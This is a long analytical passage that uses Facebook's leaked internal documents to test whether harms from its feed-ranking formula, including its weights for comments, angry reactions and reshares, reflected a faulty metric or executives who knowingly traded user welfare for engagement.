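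Yet Good Morning America reported that Haugen told the US Senate in October 2021 that bonuses still depended on a part of the MSI system. Zuckerberg has denied that Facebook rewards employees for the time people spend on it. But company representatives would not say whether any incentives depended on the algorithm's performance, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*. When a senator asked for a list of the metrics behind performance and pay, Meta (2023) replied that the process was "holistic" and did not depend on any single metric. It named safety, security and engagement as goals but gave no formula.

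These statements may all be true. A company can pay for social progress in general and still reward one team for comments, and it can ignore time spent while paying for something else that angry posts increase. It may also protect engagement without paying a bonus for it. Hao reports that employees' reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop the ones that met resistance from above. If leaders resisted anything that reduced engagement, employees would have learned to drop projects that did so.

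Bonuses are weaker evidence than launch rules. The insurance company Kerr described rewarded attendance while hoping for good work. A bonus formula indicates what staff will pursue, but it indicates what executives want only if they know what it produces and keep it anyway. The response test therefore applies to bonuses too.

### How far to trust each source

The table below lists six kinds of source, starting with the most useful for telling the two diagnoses apart. As before, *W* is the public's interest, *G* the operator's goal, *M* the metric and *L* what the system has learned to raise.

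| Source | What it can measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Company experiments | The gap between *L* and *M*, by comparing predicted with real behaviour; the gaps between *M*, *G* and *W* if the company tracked outcomes beyond the metric | Short trials, small samples, no measure of harm to the public |
| Decision memos | The gap between *G* and *W*: what executives chose and what they thought it would cost | A subordinate may have written the memo; the reason given may not be the real one |
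| Sworn testimony | What executives knew, and sometimes *G* | The witness may not have been present when executives decided |
| Leaked staff discussion | Staff's knowledge of a gap, and when they had it | Selective leaks; junior authors who decided nothing |
| Outside audits | Changes in what users see, which is part of *W* | No view of *G*, so the same result fits both diagnoses |
| Public statements | The stated goal | The author wants to persuade |

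The ranking does not measure rigour. An audit may be far more careful than a memo and still reveal nothing about the operator's goal.

An experiment is most informative alongside a record of what the company did next, and a long series of experiments and decisions would be better still. Haugen suggested to the British committee that Facebook should have to publish the results of all its experiments, so that outsiders could see patterns in how much harm it accepts for how much growth. Suppose a company had adopted every calming change that reduced visits by less than 0.1% and refused every one that reduced them by more. It would then be fairly clear how many visits the company was willing to lose for such a change, even without a leaked memo.

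Memos require careful reading because executives seldom write them. The "material tradeoff" memo is a team leader's account of what Zuckerberg told her. She had good reason to be accurate, since she was writing to colleagues who had to act on it, but he may have said it with more qualifications.

Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying under oath, but the oath does not give them knowledge of things they did not see. In her evidence in Britain, Haugen was careful to state the limits of what she knew. She estimated that about 60% of the content in Facebook's News Feed came from groups, but added that she was going from memory and had no document for the figure. Asked whether the company had a plan for extremist groups, she said she had not worked on that. When the chair asked what people like Zuckerberg knew, she described a general pattern among senior leaders, not anything he had told her.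 Her evidence is therefore more useful for establishing what the research found than for establishing the executives' motives.

Her evidence also fits a faulty objective at first and a misaligned principal later. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she said that Facebook never set out to favour divisive content, and that doing so was a side effect of its choices. She also said that the company would not give up even small amounts of growth for safety.

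The files Haugen leaked are many different sources, though people often treat them as one. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, count more than 1,300 documents, including research reports, proposals, presentations and employees' conversations. Among the titles are launch announcements, notes on changes to goal metrics and studies of *holdouts*, groups of users whom a company keeps on an older version for comparison. A launch announcement records a decision, but an employee's worried post may record only that employee's opinion. The documents also went through several stages of selection, in which Haugen chose what to copy, journalists chose what to report, and the website Gizmodo redacted the documents and released them in batches.

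Even accurate public statements can mislead. Haugen gave the committee the example of Facebook's 97% figure for hate speech, which meant that its software had found 97% of the hate speech it removed. She said the company caught 3% to 5% of all hate speech. These figures can both be true. If the company removes 40 of 1,000 hateful posts, and its software found 39 of those 40, it can report a rate of 97.5% while 960 posts remain.

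A statement is more useful when it contains a checkable claim. Meta told the senators that it would not consider an organization within the company successful if that organization's changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Meta's launch records and performance reviews could show whether it kept to that.

### How the tests can fail

An experiment can miss a small loss of users. Suppose Yara's experiment had only 20,000 users in each group and that 90% of users normally stay for a year. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.6 percentage points, so the experiment could miss a real loss of half a point. With 2 million users in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.06 points. Small losses matter to a large company. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's revenue was $86 billion in 2020, so a fall of 0.1% would have cost it $86 million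 a year. Executives who reject a fix that outsiders think would lose no money may be protecting a sum like that.

Harms can also be hard to detect. Haugen said that when Facebook divided its users into segments, 4% of the segments received 80% of the Covid misinformation. A fix that helped only users in those segments might barely change the average, so an executive who looked only at averages would see its drawbacks and no benefit.

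Short experiments have a different problem, which is that they miss slow effects. If Yara had stopped hers after two weeks, she would have seen visits fall and learned nothing about who stayed for a year. She might reasonably have kept the boost, and the response test would then have put her in the same category as Wes. Small trials also miss how the people who write the posts react to a new ranking. Publishers and political parties moved towards outrage after Facebook changed its ranking for everyone in 2018, but they would have had little reason to do so if the change had reached only a small share of users. A small trial of a calmer ranking will similarly miss any improvement that depends on publishers changing their habits.

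Executives can also avoid finding out. Facebook gave Hao a full list of its projects on misinformation, hate speech and polarization, and Hao found that no team had a mandate to work on recommendation systems in ways that might limit misinformation. A spokesperson replied that the company spreads such work among teams with the relevant expertise, and Meta gave the senators a similar answer. However, its chief technology officer had told Hao that the company's best practice was to create a dedicated team for an important and poorly defined problem. Dividing the work may have been an honest choice, but it could also have left nobody responsible for bringing executives an unwelcome answer. The best approach is to find the first credible warning that reached executives and to treat any refusal to investigate after that as their response to it.

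Such warnings can be hard to trace. A former researcher told Hao that his team had proposed changing the ranking for users who showed possible signs of depression, so that it no longer maximised engagement alone. Facebook's spokesperson could find no documentation of the proposal. Outsiders cannot tell whether it reached anyone with the authority to approve it.

Finally, executives may reject a fix for reasons unrelated to engagement. They may think it won't work, that it will hide many harmless posts, or that it will anger politicians. Hao argues that Facebook steered its Responsible AI team towards bias in algorithms partly because Republicans were accusing the company of suppressing conservatives. Facebook disputes that it did this work to protect growth or in anticipation of regulation. If executives reject a change that would both reduce visits and anger a political party, the decision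 alone does not show which effect they objected to. If they accepted another proposal that would have reduced visits as much without affecting politics, they were probably worried about the politicians.

Companies may also adopt fixes for unrelated reasons. Once journalists publish a company's research, the company can lose users, staff and political goodwill if it leaves the harm in place. Even Wes might then remove the boost, without caring any more about the public than before. Executives' actions while only they and their staff knew of the harm are therefore better evidence of their goal than their actions after publication.

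## Facebook's weight on angry reactions, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before. They had been posting less about their own lives for years, and nothing the company tried had reversed that decline. According to Hagey and Horwitz, who reviewed internal memos, staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The teams that investigated never established the cause but concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of it.

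Facebook responded with the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) score. Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018 and gave users' wellbeing as the reason, citing research that watching videos passively was worse for people than interacting with each other. Mosseri, the head of News Feed, described it in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) as a shift towards connecting with people and away from "consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, though he thought the change would be good for the business in the long run.

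Inside the company, staff also discussed a second motive: reviving comments and original posts. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. On that view, both motives supported the same policy, so nobody had to choose between them.

In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, written after Frances Haugen testified in 2021, Zuckerberg asked whether a company that put profits over people would have made a change that it knew would reduce the time they spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent did fall, citing tests from August 2018, but Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes a 2019 research note which found that time spent looking at News Feed had risen. Both could be right if people spent more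 time in the feed and less elsewhere on the site. The number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose, and according to the note, revenue did too. Zuckerberg may sincerely have expected a loss, but the change is poor evidence that Facebook would accept one for its users' sake.

### Thirty points for a comment

Under the 2018 formula, a like was worth 1 point, a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment was worth 30. Each of the five emoji reactions beside the like button ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") was also worth 5. Facebook used the points to rank posts and to measure how well the feed was doing.

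Here is how two invented posts would score:

| | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, 1 point each | 1,000 likes: 1,000 | 300 likes: 300 |
| Angry reactions, 5 points each | 40 reactions: 200 | 200 reactions: 1,000 |
| Significant comments, 30 points each | 10 comments: 300 | 60 comments: 1,800 |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **3,100** |
| **Total if angry reactions count for nothing** | **1,300** | **2,100** |

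The second post has less than a third as many likes as the first, but its score is twice as high. Removing the points for anger narrows its lead, but its comments still keep it ahead. The first post would overtake it only if Facebook also cut the value of a comment from 30 points to less than 14.

Facebook then adjusted the points for how well people knew each other. It counted responses between friends in full, but multiplied the points by 0.5 if people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If all the responses to the second post came from strangers, its 3,100 points would shrink to 930, and it would rank below the first post if that post's responses all came from friends. The adjustment therefore favoured friends somewhat over strangers' quarrels, but it didn't reduce the points for quarrels between friends.

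Facebook chose these numbers in little more than a month. According to an internal note from December 2017 that Metz describes, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. It also looked at experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used them to predict how many further posts people would write. A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested the new scale three times on a subset of users before launching it.

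However, Jenna Burrell, of the nonprofit Data & Society, points out that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words), so an insult could earn the same 30 points as a message of congratulation. If Facebook wanted friendly conversation, this is a gap between its goal, *G*, and its metric, *M*.

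### Writing for the formula

After Facebook began using the formula, some publishers and politicians changed what they wrote to suit it. The experiments behind the weights could not have shown this change.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking did not reward meaningful interactions and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had done much worse.

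Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found much the same thing that November. In a memo quoted by Metz, the researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher thought some publishers would exploit this, and wrote that the financial incentives Facebook was creating did "not appear to be aligned with our mission". The memo compared the feed to fast food, which sells well until customers learn what it does to them.

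Political parties adapted too. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported on what European parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some parties said they had changed their policies. CBS News' *Whistleblower*, the transcript of a 2021 television interview with Haugen, quotes the report's statement that the change was leading parties "into more extreme policy positions".

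These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more hostile may want to blame an algorithm. The Polish figure is one team's estimate. The firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway. The best support for the parties' accounts is that Facebook's own data pointed the same way, at least for publishers.

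Campaign teams were in effect doing reward hacking by hand. They raised the score that Facebook had chosen as a sign of good conversation, and made the conversation worse. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, acknowledged that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and said Facebook had an integrity team to track such problems down. Andy Stone, a spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook caused polarization in general, but it doesn't address the parties' narrower complaint that the formula had changed how they campaigned.

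### From five points to zero

The weight on angry reactions was a small part of this formula, but its history is unusually well documented. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace it through the files that Haugen leaked:

| Date | An angry reaction, in likes | A "love" reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
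| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook's engineers originally weighted emoji reactions above likes because choosing an emoji takes one more step than tapping "like", which they took as a sign of stronger feeling. They believed that posts with many reactions kept people on Facebook. The company also tended to put high weights on new features so that people would adopt them. It was vaguer in public, telling the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

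Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the headline on Merrill and Oremus's article for suggesting that Facebook favoured anger over happier responses. The objection is sound, because all five emojis had the same weight, and the promotion of angry posts looks like an unintended consequence. According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook cut the weight on all the reactions together in 2018, and Metz found that the weights were still equal in December 2019. Techdirt mistakenly claims that the 2018 cut applied to anger alone, which would mean that the company had recognised the problem within about a year.

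Facebook staff raised concerns about the weighting early, though at that stage they were guessing. Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces a message in which one employee, playing devil's advocate, asked whether weighting reactions so heavily would put more controversial posts than agreeable ones in the feed. Another warned of spam and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible."

In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, low-quality news, toxic posts and anti-vaccine material. Many people who clicked the angry face may have been objecting to these posts. Zuckerberg had once told a user, in a public comment, that the angry face was a way to express dislike. Anyone who followed that advice to ask for less of something made the software more likely to show it.

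In April 2019, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though Merrill and Oremus could not tell from the documents how widely the company used it. By July, staff were circulating a plan to cut the value of several emojis to that of a like, or to zero. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at four points because they seemed safer. One employee called this an easy fix, and it was easier than teaching software to recognise toxic comments. Facebook dropped the plan to extend the changes worldwide at the last minute. An employee later explained that "the voice of caution won out" because the company preferred not to treat one emotion differently from another.

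The argument resumed in 2020, when further research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of all the reactions to 1.5 points, and in September it decided to reduce anger's weight to zero. Its spokesperson Dani Lever told Merrill and Oremus in 2021 that the weight was still zero, and that the company continued to study which content gave people bad experiences in order to show less of it.

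### Scores without a ceiling

Facebook also defended against harmful posts by demoting them. If its software classified a post as harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. This worked well for most posts, because an average post scored a few hundred points. A post with 400 points would drop to 200, and competing posts would push it out of view.

But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and that a few posts had scored as high as a billion. Halved, such a score would still be 500 million, more than a million times the score of any ordinary post. Halving a post's score moves it below a rival only if the rival has more than half that score, so the demotion was weakest against the posts that were spreading fastest. One employee called it a "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

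The demotions' failure on a few extreme posts was very likely a mistake, since Facebook had paid people to build them and gained nothing when they failed. Other high weights had similar effects. Live video, which the company wanted to encourage, could count up to 600 times as much as a standard interaction, and according to one document, this caused several low-quality videos to spread very rapidly. Facebook lowered the maximum to 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

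### Why a free fix took three years

When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one of the documents, users were just as active as before. On the cost test, then, Facebook lost little or nothing by removing the harm. It also did eventually remove it, so the two tests together point to a faulty objective.

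The finding probably covers only the last step of the weight's fall from 5, since the weight was already down to 1.5. Facebook made other changes at about the same time, including to the points for "love" reactions and single-character comments, and these may account for some of the improvement.

Still, the reaction counts help explain how the change could have been useful without a downside. A 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have produced less than 2% of the points from those three sources, so removing them would barely have changed most posts' scores. On a divisive post the share could be far higher, and in the invented example above it is almost a third of the second post's total.

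Between the 2019 findings and September 2020, Facebook left in place a harm that it could have removed with little loss of engagement. One reason for the delay is that nobody could be sure of this in advance. Reactions were part of the company's effort to stop the decline in engagement, so a proposal to discount them may have looked likely to undermine that effort. The people who wanted a change had to make the case for it, whereas the original weights had needed only about a month's work. Techdirt reports Oremus's view that the larger story was how arbitrary early decisions came to be treated as the status quo.

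Staff also disagreed about whether anger was bad. One called it a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that made people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A company that counts love for more than anger is judging what people ought to feel, and executives had reason to be nervous about that. But Facebook could have reduced the weight on every reaction equally without judging any of them, as it did in 2020, and it could have done so a year earlier.

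Facebook also considered its reputation in the final decision. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal in which staff consulted the communications department on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". They chose zero. The research on harm already existed, but concern for reputation may have helped settle the exact number.

The company moved faster when the formula reduced use. In April 2018, it found that MSI was lowering the number of people in India who used Facebook each day on Android phones. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video. That took about five months, while the angry reaction kept some weight for more than a year after researchers had linked it to misinformation. The comparison is rough, since a fall in daily users is easier to measure than a rise in toxicity, but it suggests that lost use got attention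 first. Because the fix for anger didn't reduce use, we can't tell from Facebook's decision to adopt it how much use the company would have given up for a calmer feed. The April 2020 memo about a "material tradeoff" with MSI is better evidence on that point, though it concerned another part of the formula.

Facebook's leaders denied wanting an angry feed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of attributing "egregiously false motives" to the company's leadership and employees. Haugen blamed misaligned incentives rather than malice. James Barnes, an employee until 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but that its platform had become too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire.

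In a letter quoted in CBS News' *Zuckerberg Says Idea That Facebook Prioritizes Profit Above Safety* (2021), Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook promoted anger for profit, because advertisers do not want their adverts next to angry content. If he was right about the advertisers, the weight on angry reactions hurt the business as well as users, and Facebook had a commercial reason to remove it much sooner.

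## Facebook's choices when calmer feeds meant less use

Facebook lost little or nothing when it stopped counting angry reactions, so that decision is weak evidence of what its executives wanted. Their responses to other staff proposals that risked reducing use are better evidence.

### Reshares of reshares

The April 2020 memo about a "material tradeoff" concerned a part of the MSI formula that staff called *downstream MSI*, which raised a post's score if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In an invented example, two posts each earn 10 points for Ana's predicted response. If she reshares the first, her friends will probably ignore it. If she reshares the second, it will probably spread to her friends and then to theirs, collecting comments worth another 15 points. Downstream MSI therefore puts the second post at the top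 of Ana's feed because of arguments it may start among people she has never met.

Facebook's researchers found that false, toxic and violent posts were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed slowing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing it for civic and health posts helped to cut the spread of false content in early tests, and that Facebook made this change in spring 2020.

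The integrity team wanted to extend the change to other kinds of post. The existing version worked only on posts that software recognised as civic or health-related. According to Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for a month-long test, the software for civic posts had poor coverage in many countries at risk of violence. Staff would remove downstream MSI from every kind of post for a small share of users in most of the highest-risk countries, though not in the US, and compare this with two other ways of slowing reshares. They would judge each method by its effect on inflammatory and false content, and also on MSI and *sessions*, the number of times people opened Facebook.

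Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented the wider change to Zuckerberg. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote in the memo. He was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

Most conditions for the response test hold here. Zuckerberg heard about the problem from a responsible manager, the evidence came from the company's own tests, and the fix was already running for two categories of post. The cost test is harder to apply, because Hagey and Horwitz don't report how far staff expected MSI to fall or how large a drop Zuckerberg would have considered material.

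Zuckerberg might also have protected MSI because he still believed it measured good conversations, in which case his objective was faulty. But Stepanov was briefing him on false and divisive content, and some of the MSI at stake came from people's responses to that content. If he accepted her evidence, he could no longer assume that every lost point was a lost conversation between friends. The memo is therefore fairly strong evidence of a misaligned principal, although it records a condition he set and not a final refusal.

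### Posts that users called bad for the world

In November 2020, Facebook staff shared their findings from several experiments under the name "P(Bad for the World)". According to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), the company first asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be called bad. The team then trained a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and had the feed demote them.

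In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this weaker version, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

The two experiments put an upper limit on how many visits Facebook would give up to reduce the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the strong version removed 30% of the views of bad posts and lost 2 visits in every 1,000, while the weak version removed 10% and lost no visits. By choosing the weak version, the company declined to give up 2 visits per 1,000 to remove another 20 percentage points of harmful views. It therefore valued each point at no more than a tenth of a visit per 1,000. The experiments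 don't set a lower limit, because a company that put almost no value on a calmer feed could also have adopted the weak version.

Roose and colleagues don't give the real figures, and the diagnosis depends on them. Many well-meaning executives would have rejected the strong version if it had cut visits by 5%, but rejecting it over a 0.05% drop would be much more damning. An intermediate version might also have removed more of the harm while losing few visits, and a result from one would have narrowed the estimate.

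In the survey, users judged posts by their effect on the world, not by their own enjoyment. Someone can enjoy a post and still think it does damage, and visit counts reflect the enjoyment but not the damage to other people. Executives could argue that people who visit less often must be getting less out of the feed, and that may be true, but it doesn't address that damage.

It is also unclear who rejected the strong version. According to the summary, the loss of sessions "motivated us to try a different approach", so the team may have dropped the strong version before asking anyone senior. If so, the episode is evidence of what staff thought their superiors would accept. Several employees told Roose and colleagues that they often had to show that a fix would not reduce growth or anger powerful partisans.

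Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changed News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and the people who spoke to the reporters had no decision-making authority. His first statement is consistent with what happened, because sessions are a different measure from time spent and a loss can be decisive without being the only consideration. His second is a good reason to be cautious about the interviews, but the reporters had also read the summary. The experiments are evidence of a misaligned principal, though weaker evidence than the memo, because the choice isn't attributed to a named executive.

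That same month, Facebook briefly ran a calmer feed anyway. False stories about the presidential election were spreading, and Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score for publishers' journalism. CNN and NPR became more visible, while partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less so. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent. The effect on time spent was unclear, so the episode shows at most that Zuckerberg would briefly risk some loss of use in an emergency.

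### Extremist groups and super-sharers

Facebook's staff had been having such arguments for years. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. Lee found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. According to the presentation, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's own recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

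The 64% is a share of joins, so it does not mean that most of the groups Facebook recommended were extremist. Some of the people who joined might have found the groups anyway. A comparison with, say, gardening groups would help. If recommendations accounted for 64% of joins there too, the tools had no particular bias towards extremism, although they still made extremist groups larger. The presentation is good evidence that staff knew of a harm in 2016, but it does not show why the company built the tools that way.

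In 2017 and 2018, a task force called Common Ground looked for ways to make users less hostile to each other without trying to change their opinions. It suggested letting moderators move a quarrel about vaccines from a parenting group into a temporary subgroup. It also suggested recommending a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily encounter. The team warned that its proposals might lower engagement and called some of them "antigrowth". In September 2018, managers told News Feed staff that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value", and Common Ground later disbanded.

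The executives had been warned that calmer feeds would mean less use, but Horwitz and Seetharaman do not report that anyone rejected these proposals for that reason. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that improperly acquired users' data, had made Facebook defensive, and the team's main advocate, Chris Cox, left after a disagreement about encrypted messaging. Executives may also have doubted that Facebook was to blame for polarization. People who heard Zuckerberg speak privately said he thought social media bore little responsibility for it.

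Later research gave that view some support. During the 2020 election, outside researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users, and Fortune (2023) reports that this had no measurable effect on polarization. When they removed reshared posts in another experiment, users saw much less news from untrustworthy sources. The case against reshares is therefore stronger for false content than for polarization, and the end of Common Ground is only weak evidence of a misaligned principal.

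The News Feed integrity team under Carlos Gomez Uribe proposed *Sparing Sharing*, a plan to reduce the spread of posts that the most active accounts disproportionately favoured. Facebook's ranking counted actions, so a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence than one who responded to 15. The most active accounts were also far more partisan than average, and some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. The proposal reached Zuckerberg.

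Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, reportedly objected that this would be unfair to a Girl Scout troop that shared large numbers of posts to sell cookies. Kaplan did not remember the example, but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. If the effect was proportional to the weighting, a change that would have halved a post's reach would now reduce it by a tenth.

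According to people briefed on the meeting, Zuckerberg also asked the team not to bring him anything like that again. That request is more revealing than the 80%, because an executive who declines to hear about further fixes has also made a choice about the harm. But the recorded objections were about fairness, and Uribe blamed executives' narrow focus on American politics, so the episode is poor evidence that Zuckerberg was protecting engagement.

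### Refusals over politics

Facebook had found more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the US, so even a measure that looked neutral, such as demoting clickbait headlines, affected conservatives more. Republicans were accusing the company of bias at the time. Major ranking changes made for integrity reasons needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments as well as from engineering managers. Facebook stopped work on a classifier for extremely polarised content because the policy team objected.

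Political objections also stopped or limited changes with no known effect on use. In August 2019, an employee described Facebook's decision to drop an update that would have favoured "high quality" news. Gizmodo reports that employees repeatedly attributed such decisions to a fear of seeming to favour certain publications. Roose and colleagues describe two more changes that met political objections. "Correct the record" would have notified people who had interacted with false news and directed them to a fact-check. Policy executives reportedly vetoed it because too many of the notices would have gone to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Another tool demoted "hate bait", posts that don't break the rules themselves but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook restricted the tool to groups, reportedly because on pages it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers.

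Rosen disputed both accounts. He said that "correct the record" had worked less well than the company hoped, and that the hate-bait tool could punish publishers for their followers' comments or let an enemy bury a page by spamming it. His objection to the hate-bait tool is serious, because a rule that demotes posts for the replies they attract lets hostile readers influence which posts are demoted.

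Kaplan called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", according to people familiar with his comments. His objection is partly a disagreement about what is good for the public. An executive who sincerely thinks adults should choose their own arguments may be wrong about *W*, but is not knowingly sacrificing it. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the review process, said it arose from a reasonable worry about engineers letting their politics influence the platform.

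Political balance can also be a form of self-interest. An internal Facebook document on political influence quotes the complaint that one department was responsible both for the platform's rules and for "keeping governments happy". If executives left a harm in place to avoid regulation, the principal was still misaligned, though it wanted political safety rather than outrage. These refusals are ambiguous evidence of that motive, and almost no evidence of how much engagement Facebook would have given up.

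### What ranking was worth

In February 2018, a researcher all but switched off Facebook's News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the results, which Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes at length. Engagement fell significantly. People hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many from public pages they did not follow. But they also scrolled for longer in search of something interesting, so they saw more adverts and Facebook made more money from them. This complicates the simplest profit explanation, that Facebook promoted quarrels because they sold adverts.

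A company trying to maximize immediate advertising revenue would have switched ranking off for everyone. Facebook kept it, which is good evidence that immediate revenue was not its overriding goal. It may have wanted satisfied users, high engagement, or long-term revenue, which it could lose if annoyed users left. Any of these goals would have been a reason to keep ranking, so the decision does not show which one Facebook had. The "bad for the world" experiments are more useful here because engagement and the public's interest conflicted in them, and Facebook chose the version that protected engagement.

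Jeff Horwitz, who reported on many of these documents, said in a talk covered by Harvard Gazette (2021) that Zuckerberg was not "just trying to get another buck", and called the company "deeply partisan in favor of Facebook". His description fits a misaligned principal whose goal is the size and use of the platform.

The experiment also complicates one of the company's defences. Rosen (2020), *Investments to Fight Polarization*, replied to Horwitz and Seetharaman by accusing them of using "a couple of isolated initiatives" to suggest that Facebook did not care. Rosen said Facebook had restricted recommendations of groups that repeatedly broke its rules, demoted false stories and reduced clickbait, "sometimes at the expense of revenues", but he gave no figures. Even if he was right, revenue and engagement can move in opposite directions, so losing revenue doesn't necessarily mean losing what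 the company most wanted. His list also included the 2018 switch to posts from friends and family. Stepanov had briefed Zuckerberg on a harmful part of the formula behind that switch a month before Rosen's reply.

### Less politics, then more

From 2021, Facebook set out to show people less politics, even though political quarrels attract comments. This is harder to explain for anyone who thinks the company would never give up engagement. Stepanov and Gupta, both managers, announced the change in *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), and the company added dated updates to their post. A Wall Street Journal excerpt on Election Law Blog describes a harsher plan that the company did not announce.

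| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Facebook tests showing less political content to small shares of users in four countries |
| August 2021 | Some tests give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and more to predicted complaints |
| Late 2021 | Zuckerberg and the board order staff to demote "sensitive" topics as much as possible |
| June 2022 | Zuckerberg ends the harsher plan |
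| July 2022 | Facebook reduces the weight on comments and shares for political posts worldwide |
| January 2025 | Meta announces that it will stop reducing political content |

The August 2021 tests resembled the fix that Zuckerberg had resisted 16 months earlier. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, said the downsides of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits. According to Social Media Today, politics fell from 6% of feed views around the 2020 election to less than 3%, and this did not increase engagement.

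If executives hoped that no longer rewarding comments on political posts would increase use, they did not think of the change as a sacrifice. Social Media Today describes the aim as getting growth in use back on track. Facebook also had reasons to act whether or not it cared about the public, because advertisers and investors had been pressing it to clean up its role in politics, which the Capitol riot had made notorious. Politics was a small part of the feed, so Facebook risked losing less use by making the change there than by making it everywhere.

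Internal analysts concluded that the harsher plan would achieve its aim at a "high and inefficient cost", according to Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Under the plan, views of high-quality publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and charitable donations through Facebook fell. An operator that cared only about the public might therefore have ended the plan too, so Facebook's decision to end it is not clear evidence that the company put use ahead of the public interest. Company spokeswoman Dani Lever told The Washington Times (2023) that people wanted less politics but still wanted to be able to engage with it, and that the final version gave them that.

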